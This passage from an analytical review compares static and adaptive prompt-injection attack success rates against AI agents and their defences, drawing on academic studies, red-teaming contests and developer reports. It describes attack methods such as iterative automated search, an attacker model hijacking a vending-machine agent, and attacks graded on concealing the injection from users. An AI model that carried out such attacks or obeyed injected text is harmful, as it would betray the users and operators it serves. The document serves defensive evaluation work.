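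RETA, a defence also built by He and colleagues, trains the model to check in writing whether its next action follows from the user's request. On Qwen with RETA, the adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time on average, and the most effective attack succeeded in three of the 40 cases. These are the developers' own figures, on the benchmark they used to select their model.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested three newer models without a special defence. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, of which 11 are indirect injections and most of the others involve leaking private data. The agent has no working tools, so the scorer checks its written output for a forbidden disclosure, decision or action. A language model attacks for up to 15 rounds and sees the earlier replies, while the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. There were 945 of these contests,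 called battles.

The attacker won between 0 and 1 per cent of battles in the first round, depending on the defending model, and between 7.9 and 16.8 per cent within 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract gives 8.3 to 19.0 per cent for the same design.

The next table compares results from these studies. The figures for He and colleagues are averages over several attacks, not the highest rates quoted above. Jain and colleagues used no fixed template, so their "static" figure is the success rate of the first attempt.

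| Study | Defence | Model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | What the attacker sees | Budget | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | Agent's output | 800 queries | 80 |
| Nasr and colleagues | MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76% | Agent's output | 800 queries | 80 |
| Nasr and colleagues | MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 95% | Output and full design | 800 queries | 80 |
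| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | Output and detector's score | 800 queries | 80 |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% | Number of successes | 6 new texts per target | 389 |
| Ma and colleagues | DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% | Number of successes | 6 new texts per target | 389 |
| Ma and colleagues | Progent | GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 7.7% | Number of successes | 6 new texts per target | 389 |
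| Ma and colleagues | CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | Number of successes | 6 new texts per target | 389 |
| He and colleagues | PIGuard | Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 33.8% | Agent's behaviour | Varies by attack | 420 static, 40 adaptive |
| He and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | Qwen3-4B | 3.5% | 12.5% | Agent's behaviour | Varies by attack | 420 static, 40 adaptive |
| Jain and colleagues | None | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | Replies and scorer's feedback | 15 attempts | 21 (315 battles) |
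| Jain and colleagues | None | GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | Replies and scorer's feedback | 15 attempts | 21 (315 battles) |
| Jain and colleagues | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | Replies and scorer's feedback | 15 attempts | 21 (315 battles) |

PIGuard appears in three of the studies, with very different results. Nasr and colleagues found it the most resistant detector. In the tests by He and colleagues, it had the second-lowest static attack success rate on both models but the highest average adaptive rate, slightly above the rate with no defence. One reason may be that the three studies did not test quite the same defence. PIGuard cut the share of completed user tasks by 35 percentage points on Gemini in one study and by 23 points on GPT-4o-mini in another, but Qwen completed slightly more tasks with it than without. The detector that He and colleagues ran therefore probably removed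 much less text.

### What changes between the static and the adaptive test

An adaptive attack usually gets more attempts than a fixed template, and it may use text written for one scenario or some knowledge of the defence. In some studies, the test cases and the rules for counting successes also differ. The following table shows how far each comparison isolates one of these differences.

| Comparison | Same cases | Attempts counted per case | What else changes |
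|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues: template and search | Yes | 1 against up to 800 | Text, feedback, fit to the scenario |
| Nasr and colleagues: MELON's design unknown and known | Yes | Equal | Knowledge of the design |
| Ma and colleagues: template and AutoDojo | Yes | 1 each, after AutoDojo's search | Text, feedback |
| He and colleagues: static and adaptive attacks | No | 1 against many | Text, feedback, choice of cases |
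| Jain and colleagues: first round and 15 rounds | Yes | 1 against up to 15 | Feedback |
| Jain and colleagues: with and without history | Yes | Equal | Access to earlier attempts and replies |

### More attempts or better ones

Nasr and colleagues did not test an attacker that writes 800 texts without any feedback, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition. Their search program writes eight texts at a time, and on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro the median number of queries to the first success was 13. Half of the successful searches therefore ended by the second batch, when the program had received feedback at most once. In those scenarios, most of the advantage over the template probably came from writing new texts for each scenario. On GPT-5 Mini the median was 58, in the eighth batch, so the program had more chances to use feedback.

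AutoDojo shows a similar pattern against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. Its success rate was 26.0 per cent with two new texts per target, 28.0 per cent with six and 30.8 per cent with twelve, so extra attempts explain little of the rise from zero. The program starts with a list of writing styles, general knowledge of how defences work and examples from earlier attacks. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, PIGuard deletes nearly all of AgentDojo's template because it reads like a command, but AutoDojo's text passes because it looks like an ordinary part of a bill. Much of the gap may therefore come from replacing a conspicuous old text with an inconspicuous new one, and a better collection of fixed texts might have revealed part of it.

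CAISI's agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025 supports this reading. Red-teamers wrote new attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the success rate rose from 11 per cent for the strongest existing attack to 81 per cent for the strongest new one. This shows that new wording can have a very large effect without a long search in each scenario. CAISI's 25 repeated attempts had added only 23 points, but from a much higher starting rate, so comparing the two increases doesn't show whether wording or repetition matters more.

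Repetition could explain Jain and colleagues' headline result as well as adaptation could. Against Claude Opus 4.6, no first attempt succeeded in 315 battles, but 7.9 per cent of battles ended in success within 15 rounds. If the attacker learned nothing and each attempt had a 0.55 per cent chance of success in every battle, 15 attempts would succeed 7.9 per cent of the time, and the chance of seeing no success in 315 first attempts would be about 18 per cent. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 12 per cent, and neither chance is low enough to reject repetition as the explanation.

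Their second experiment rules it out, at least for three scenarios. One attacker could see its earlier attempts and the model's replies, and succeeded in 13 of 36 battles. Another had the same number of attempts, 15, but no history, and succeeded in none of 36. If the battles were independent, the upper bound on the success rate without history would be 8 per cent, far below the other attacker's 36 per cent. With only three scenarios the battles are probably not independent, but the difference is large.

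In this experiment, an attacker that can't see its earlier texts may keep writing almost the same one. Some of the benefit of history may come from avoiding repeats, which doesn't require any information about the defence. Adding a group that could see its own texts but not the replies would separate the two effects. Jain and colleagues ran this control on models without a special defence, so it also doesn't show how much adaptation contributed to the gaps for PIGuard or MetaSecAlign.

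### Which cases the attacker faces

He and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on only 40 cases because a full run was too expensive. They chose cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable, but measured static attack success rates on all 420 cases. The same attacks can therefore have a higher success rate on the 40 cases than on the full set.

A rough calculation suggests that selection could explain much more of the gap for MetaSecAlign than for PIGuard. An average static attack broke 140 of the 420 cases (33.3 per cent) on undefended Qwen and 14 with PIGuard. If those 14 were all among the 140, and the 40 cases were a random sample of the 140, PIGuard's static rate on the sample would be about 10 per cent instead of 3.3. Its average adaptive rate was 33.8 per cent, so most of the gap would remain. For MetaSecAlign, the same assumptions give a static rate of 10.6 per cent,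 compared with an adaptive rate of 12.5. Selection alone could therefore explain nearly all of the average gap for that defence, although not the highest rates.

Even on the 40 cases selected as vulnerable, the adaptive attacks succeeded against the undefended Qwen model only 32.1 per cent of the time on average, slightly less often than the static attacks did across all 420 cases. This average covers six attacks of very uneven quality, so it is a poor estimate of what the best attacker could do. The highest of the six rates will tend to be an overestimate, because with only 40 cases chance can easily raise or lower each rate by ten percentage points or more. To correct for the selection of cases, He and colleagues could simply report the static rates on the same 40.

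While designing the benchmark, Jain and colleagues revised scenarios towards tasks that "allow successful attacks to emerge over multiple rounds". This is sensible for a benchmark of adaptive attacks, since a scenario where attacks succeed at once or never succeed gives little information. But it also makes a low first-round success rate and a later rise more likely, so the size of the increase may differ in scenarios chosen for other reasons.

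Two studies that use AgentDojo can have little overlap in the cases they test. Nasr and colleagues left out banking, and Ma and colleagues left out workspace because their agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in over half of its cases. Banking accounts for most of AutoDojo's success against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo succeeded in 56.3 per cent of banking cases, 15.2 per cent of Slack cases and 8.6 per cent of travel cases. Without banking, its overall success rate falls from 28.0 to 11.4 per cent.

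The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify the whole action, such as changing an address to one the user gives, from requests that tell the agent to do whatever a document says. AutoDojo beat PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 17.3 per cent of the fully specified cases and 54.2 per cent of the open-ended ones. The second figure is imprecise because there were only 24 open-ended cases, but the template also worked much more often on open-ended requests when there was no defence, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to AutoDojo. A tester could considerably change the gap between static and adaptive results by changing the mix of requests.

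### Older and newer models

The most striking figures come from models that were easy to attack. AutoDojo's 28.0 per cent success rate against PIGuard is the highest of five results. With other models behind the same defence, the rates were 10.5 per cent for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The static attack success rate was zero on all five models. Quoting only the 28.0 per cent figure would correctly show that PIGuard has a weakness, but it would greatly overstate how often this attacker can exploit it with the other models.

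On Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defence, AutoDojo's success rate was still only 1.8 per cent (seven of 389 cases). A model's own resistance can therefore produce low adaptive scores as well as low static ones. AutoDojo's small attack budget may also explain the low rate. GPT-5 Mini also had a static rate of zero, but an attack with 800 queries per scenario broke it in 75 per cent of scenarios. AutoDojo used only six texts per target, so its result cannot show whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would resist a search of that size.

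None of these comparisons shows how much the gap between static and adaptive results would shrink on a newer model, because the attackers changed along with the models. Kurakin and colleagues came closest. They used the same attacker and budget against successive Gemini models, and the success rate fell almost to zero on the newest. The results for older models still show that the defences themselves added little protection, but they are weak evidence about the success rate a company would see if it put the same defence around a model from late 2026.

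### Knowledge and counting rules

Against MELON, the fixed template succeeded 23 per cent of the time, and a search with no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Knowledge of the defence added 19 percentage points, bringing the rate to 95 per cent. Most of the gap between the template and the informed search therefore did not depend on that knowledge.

More information doesn't always help an automated attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo the reason for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores, AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 per cent. The program had started writing texts that passed the detector but no longer persuaded the agent. A low rate from a fully informed attacker can therefore still result from a weakness in the attacker. But telling the program which individual user tasks it had broken raised the rate in the travel environment from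 8.6 to 15.7 per cent.

An adaptive attacker's success also depends on whether the defending system keeps a record of earlier attempts. In Jain and colleagues' main design, the model has no such record. When they let the model keep one in three scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent. An assistant that processes each email separately resembles the main design, while one that keeps a long memory may resemble the version with a record. An adaptive result for one of these assistants need not apply to the other, even if both run on the same model.

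The rules for counting attacks can also make an adaptive attack look weaker than a fixed template. Against Spotlighting on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rate was 46.8 per cent, compared with 51.7 per cent for the template. Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what newly written attacks add, so they required AutoDojo's final text to be new, even where the template worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, as they acknowledge, so a lower rate for AutoDojo doesn't mean that a defence is safer against adaptive attackers.

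Nasr and colleagues and Jain and colleagues count one success in a long series as a win, which favours the attacker. Jain and colleagues checked how repeatable such wins are by saving the texts from 62 successful battles and sending each sequence to a model three more times. The texts worked again in 67.2 per cent of trials on the same model, but in only 11.8 per cent on a different model. An attacker therefore can't necessarily break a scenario at will just because it counts as broken. The low rate on other models also suggests why a benchmark of saved attacks can give a new model a score near zero before anyone has tried to attack that model specifically.

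## Human red-teaming and developers' own reports

After testing defences with automated search, Nasr and colleagues tested many of them with human red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses. Their online contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired one AgentDojo user task with one attacker goal. Participants wrote an attack text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text if it failed. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. According to the paper, participants beat every challenge.

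The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each. The search succeeded in 20 (69 per cent), with up to 800 queries per scenario.

### One attacker or a crowd

The contest's 100 per cent is the share of scenarios that at least one participant broke, so it is a poor guide to how often a single attacker would succeed. Suppose 300 people try a scenario and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, but an attack by one of them, picked at random, would fail 99 times out of 100. The query budget in the comparison also seems to apply to each participant separately, so the participants together may have made far more attempts than the search did.

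Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the automated search, but the search did better than the other two participants. Nasr and colleagues add that participants' effort varied between scenarios, and that the search ran only once on each and would probably do better with more runs. The contest is therefore good evidence that a large group finds weaknesses that one automated search misses, but much weaker evidence that a skilled person does better than the search.

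The crowd's result is the better guide for an assistant sold to the public, while the individual results are more relevant for an internal tool that few outsiders can reach.

The contest's success rates per submission are hard to interpret. In the Slack scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7 per cent succeeded with it. The same model's rate also rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent with the Prompt Guard detector. These increases are more likely to result from the contest rules than from the defences making the model easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The defended and undefended challenges also used the same task and goal, so participants may have reused a text that worked in one to attack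 the other.

Some of the rates are 0.0 per cent, including those for GPT-5 in a travel scenario with and without a detector. This seems to contradict the statement that participants beat every challenge. Rounding could explain it, since one success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0, but the paper doesn't include an explanation.

### A low rate per attempt and many broken scenarios

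*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate per attempt, which is 3.2 per cent. However, participants could try a text and see the agent's response before asking for a verdict, and they asked for only 67,634 verdicts. The success rate per verdict is 12.8 per cent.

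The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew which action they had to trigger. In most scenarios, success also required that the agent's final reply to the user give no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

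The concealment rule makes the reported rates lower than the rates at which attackers got models to take the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply met the concealment rule in about half of those cases, so its reported rate is 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 has a reported rate of 0.5 per cent, but its reply met the rule in only 23.7 per cent of the cases where it took the action, which implies that it did so in roughly 2 per cent of attempts.

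These two models had the highest and lowest success rates in the contest. The main results cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a trial round.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successes (calculated) | about 60 | about 1,670 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

More than nine in ten attacks on Gemini failed, but at least one succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios. Even 37 successes in 12,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.3 per cent, would break every scenario if each success were in a different one. The roughly 60 successes against Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore have been spread across all the scenarios or confined to one.

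Participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly, at about 324 per scenario, with every attempt having a 0.5 per cent chance of success whatever the scenario, they would have broken about 30. The difference suggests that some scenarios were much easier than others, that participants concentrated on the ones where they were making progress, or both. Participants chose their own targets, so some of the 24 unbroken scenarios may have received few serious attempts.

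The number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and did not level off. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's number of attackers and its attack success rate. They also hid the models' names so that participants couldn't target a particular company. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the rates, which depend on how many novices took part and how often people resubmitted slight variations of an attack, since the software removed only exact duplicates.

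### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues then saved 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models and two others. The saved attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model in this test, and 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest.

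How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. Of the 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a more basic weakness, which other models share, to beat a robust model, while simpler tricks are enough to beat a vulnerable one.

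The overall rate on a robust model therefore depends on how many of the saved attacks came from other robust models, and few did. Even the 2.5 per cent rate for Claude Opus 4.5 includes the 44 saved attacks that came from that model. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when retried on the same model, so at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes were probably repeats. Without those repeats, the rate falls to about 1.7 per cent or less.

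### Replaying a contest is a static test

The contest was adaptive, but replaying its saved attacks on a later model is a static test. The attackers never saw that model, and nobody revises an attack after the model resists it. The attackers' inventiveness makes the set more varied and realistic than a handful of templates, but the attacks were written to beat the models of late 2025.

Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks transferred from this contest succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, citing Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. They conclude that human red-teaming in Gray Swan's contests is close to saturation. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because replaying old attacks doesn't measure how well people would do if they attacked the new models directly.

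A rate below 1 per cent shows that the new models resist almost all of the texts that worked a year earlier, which protects users from attackers who copy published or leaked texts. But the rate is an average over attacks, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded could be far higher. If the test used all 2,679 saved attacks, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean 26 successes, which could fall in as many as 26 of the 41 scenarios.

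The saved attacks are also far from independent. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that framed the conversation as a simulation, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A model that learned to recognise this framing would resist all 63. If a model resisted the whole set, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.11 per cent with 2,679 independent trials, but 7.0 per cent if each of the 41 scenarios counted as one trial. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the set.

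Developers may also have seen the attacks before. Dziemian and colleagues gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, to help the companies improve their models. If a company trains a model on those attacks and then tests it on the same ones, a low attack success rate may show only that the model has learned them.

### GPT-Red and three scores for one model

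OpenAI has published both a replay and an adaptive test on scenarios from the same contest. The adaptive attacker is GPT-Red, a language model trained to find prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against other models. It earned a reward when its attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The training used about as much compute as the final reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

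GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprotected files. Like other adaptive attackers, it tests and revises its texts, then submits the version it rates highest. It may have access to the defending model's full record of actions and the probabilities that model assigned to its own words. Other programs reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach.

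Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 after training it on attacks from GPT-Red. When they replayed the human attacks from the contest, the scorer recorded one success, but a person inspected it and judged it to be a scoring error, so the corrected success rate was zero. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios and could revise its attacks, the average success rate was below 4 per cent. OpenAI's safeguards outside the model were off, which Wallace and colleagues say makes the rate higher than real attackers would achieve.

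GPT-5.6 did worse on other material that OpenAI had kept out of its training. This included the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks (the model had trained only on the weaker half), as well as whole datasets and types of task. Between 11 and nearly 50 per cent of these attacks succeeded. Wallace and colleagues warn that scoring errors and ambiguous cases can keep any model from a perfect score, but the gap between these results and the zero is large. Replaying saved attacks can be a hard test if the attacks are recent and strong, and the zero on the contest attacks is due in large part to their age.

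The adaptive result of under 4 per cent may understate how often a different attacker would succeed, because GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplied the attacks for the test. Wallace and colleagues did try to keep GPT-Red from becoming too narrow. They trained it against many defending models, because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a single kind of attack.

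On the contest's scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants had. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the participants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did better when it could test its attacks. Dziemian and colleagues had called their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants knew so much about each scenario, but GPT-Red's results show that a stronger attacker can exceed those rates. Wallace and colleagues don't claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack that it does not try.

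They also compared revision with repetition by giving an attacker model without special training the same number of queries in two conditions. In one it made independent attempts, and in the other it built on its earlier attempts. Revision succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The test used direct injection, so the size of the advantage may differ for indirect injection.

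In one experiment, GPT-Red attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, set the prices and took messages from customers on Slack. GPT-Red was first given a description of the agent and a simulated copy to practise on. Its attack on the real system then achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering an item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that an attacker who practises in private can succeed against a real agent without knowing exactly how it works.

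### Anthropic's figures by attempt and setting

Anthropic includes tests of prompt-injection robustness in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the model's accompanying safety document. Its cards have reported attack success rates after different numbers of attempts, which shows the effect of persistence. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred, on a Gray Swan benchmark. As with CAISI's repeated attempts, some cases were much harder to attack than average, since the last figure would have been 99 per cent if all cases had been equally vulnerable.

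The setting can affect an attack's success more than the model does, so a zero result in one setting may not hold in another. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

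The zero for coding did not recur in later tests. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09 per cent with safeguards on. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, but it seems at least as likely that the test was harder.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates on an indirect prompt injection benchmark. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 0.2 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, so repetition alone could explain the rise for Opus 5.

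Anthropic also reports a zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says that no attack on Opus 5's browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios. For Opus 4.8, professional red-teamers had attacked 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. If the Opus 5 scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that the same procedure would break is 2.3 per cent. The result is impressive if skilled people made many attempts against Opus 5 itself, but if Anthropic reused texts that had worked on earlier models, the test was another replay of old attacks.

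The table sets out the developers' results. "Unclear" means that the published figures cited above don't settle the point.

| Model and test | Attacks | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, contest attacks | Replayed | Unclear | Unclear | 0% after one correction |
| GPT-5.6, contest scenarios | Adaptive | Several, averaged | Off | Below 4% |
| Recent Gemini models, contest attacks | Replayed | Unclear | Unclear | Below 1% |
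| Claude Opus 5, injection benchmark | Unclear | 1 / 15 | Unclear | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 0% of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Adaptive | 1 | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Unclear | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Unclear | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |

Except for the result on 129 browser scenarios, these results are percentages given without the number of cases, so readers can't calculate upper bounds from them.

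### What developers can test and outsiders cannot check

Developers can run tests that most academics cannot. They can attack a model before its release, and they can switch off the safeguards around it to measure the model's own resistance separately from the protection of the whole product. An outsider who attacks a commercial assistant usually sees only the combined result. Developers also know what they trained a model on, so they can keep a set of attacks out of training, whereas academics can only guess whether a model has seen a public benchmark. Few universities could pay for as much computing as it took to train GPT-Red, an attacker model.

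The developer also chooses the attacker, the number of attempts, the scenarios and the scorer, and decides which results to publish. OpenAI's correction of its single recorded success may well have been right, but outsiders have to trust its judgement. If whoever checked the results looked only at recorded successes, the corrections could lower the success rate but never raise it, because the check would not find real successes that the scorer had missed.

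Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests either. Gray Swan withholds most of the contest's attack texts to prevent misuse. It has published the test software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model, and it offers to run the full set on request. The contest is more independent than a company's own tests, but AI developers sponsored it, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

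OpenAI and Anthropic publish very different results for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that no human attack from the contest worked on the model. In Anthropic's comparison, reproduced by Schneier on Security, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 20.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, ten times the rate for Anthropic's own Opus 5. Both figures may be correct, since OpenAI's zero comes from replayed texts while Anthropic's figure allows 15 attempts, and the companies may also have used different attacks. But each company's test favours its own model, and a buyer can't tell from the percentages which result is closer to what an attacker would achieve.

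## When an adaptive attacker also finds nothing

A zero success rate from an adaptive attacker is stronger evidence than one from fixed templates, but how much stronger depends on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues describe their attackers in enough detail to show how, against the same model, some can fail in every scenario while another succeeds in a third of them.

### One target and seven attackers

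Their program runs sixteen copies of a language model in eight teams of two. Each copy writes attack texts, tests them on the defending model and sees the score and the response. It can also read a leaderboard of the best texts so far and post notes for the other copies. Each team starts with a description of one kind of attack, taken from a collection that Kurakin and colleagues built by attacking an older Gemini model. Each copy may test up to 20 texts, so the program can make up to 320 queries per scenario, but it stops as soon as one text works.

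Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models and used harmless attacker goals in all 100 scenarios. They scored only the model's next action after it read the injected text, so an agent that made the attacker's tool call one step later would count as having resisted.

The report gives resistance rates, meaning the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed. The table shows attack success rates for the first 150 queries, which are 100 minus the resistance rates.

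| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
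| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

None of the three Flash attackers broke Argon in any scenario. If the 100 scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that one of these attackers would break within 150 queries is 3.0 per cent. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, it broke the copy in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 per cent with all 320. The bound may well be correct for the Flash attackers, but it doesn't apply to an attacker with a better model.

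The zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash is also uncertain, because a second table in the report gives 0.9 per cent. In a single run over 100 scenarios, each success adds one percentage point, so 0.9 must come from several runs or a different number of cases. The two tables also give different success rates for the same attacker against Gemini 3.6 Flash (89 and 83 per cent), which suggests that repeated runs can differ by several points. One success in 100 scenarios would raise the upper bound to 4.7 per cent.

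The second table includes three attackers that use open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never broke Argon within 150 queries, but GLM-5.3 broke it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios and Kimi K3 in 3.3 per cent. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at prompt injection also tend to be better at other kinds of hacking. Argon was the best attacker and also scored 87.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the others scored between 22.3 and 54.4. Five attackers are too few to establish the link. If it holds, a zero result against today's attackers will become less reassuring as the models available to attackers improve.

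Even the 34 per cent may be too low, because the collection of attack ideas stayed fixed during those tests. In a separate experiment, Argon started with an empty collection and attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. It broke 65 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries when the collection stayed empty, and 95 per cent when the program could add successful ideas and reuse them in later scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues ran this comparison only against Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the effect of a growing collection on attacks against Argon itself is unknown.

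### A campaign is one trial

A hundred scenarios with 150 queries each make 15,000 failed queries. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.02 per cent on the success rate, but the queries are not independent, because the attacker wrote many of the texts in response to earlier failures. Kaur argues that for an adaptive attacker the trial is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. To run a second, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

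The 100 campaigns against Argon come close to this standard, since each scenario had its own search and the collection of ideas did not change. Letting the program reuse its successes would make the attacker stronger, but the campaigns would no longer be independent.

Rerunning an attack search with a new random seed can matter a great deal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a guided search in which one model wrote attack texts, another judged them, and the search developed the most promising. One version looked for texts that would work across many tasks. The experimenters ran it four times with different random seeds and tested each resulting text six times on each of 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. Against GPT-5, the texts succeeded in only 4.7 per cent of tests, but they succeeded at least once on 30 per cent of the pairs. With only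 one test per pair from each run, that share could be at most about 19 per cent, so the 30 per cent evidently counts the repeated tests as well.

When the experimenters ran a separate search for each pair, the average success rate against GPT-5 was almost the same, at 4.5 per cent. But the successes were concentrated in fewer pairs, so these searches broke only about 14 per cent of them.

The four general-purpose texts never succeeded against GPT-5 in the unseen travel environment. Each text failed all six tests on each of the 20 pairs, for a total of 480 failures. If the tests were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.6 per cent. But the texts came from only four campaigns, and if each campaign counts as one trial, up to 53 per cent of such campaigns might produce a text that works in the travel environment.

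### What a positive control can show

A failed campaign is evidence of security only if the same campaign would probably have succeeded against an insecure system. Kaur compares the chance that a campaign breaks a system with an unacceptable risk with the chance that it breaks one with an acceptable risk. If these chances are 90 and 10 per cent, a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards the system being acceptable. A test with fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far towards a failure rate of 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. If the campaign breaks 90 per cent of unacceptable systems but also 85 per cent of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns shift the odds less than eightfold. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real attacker.

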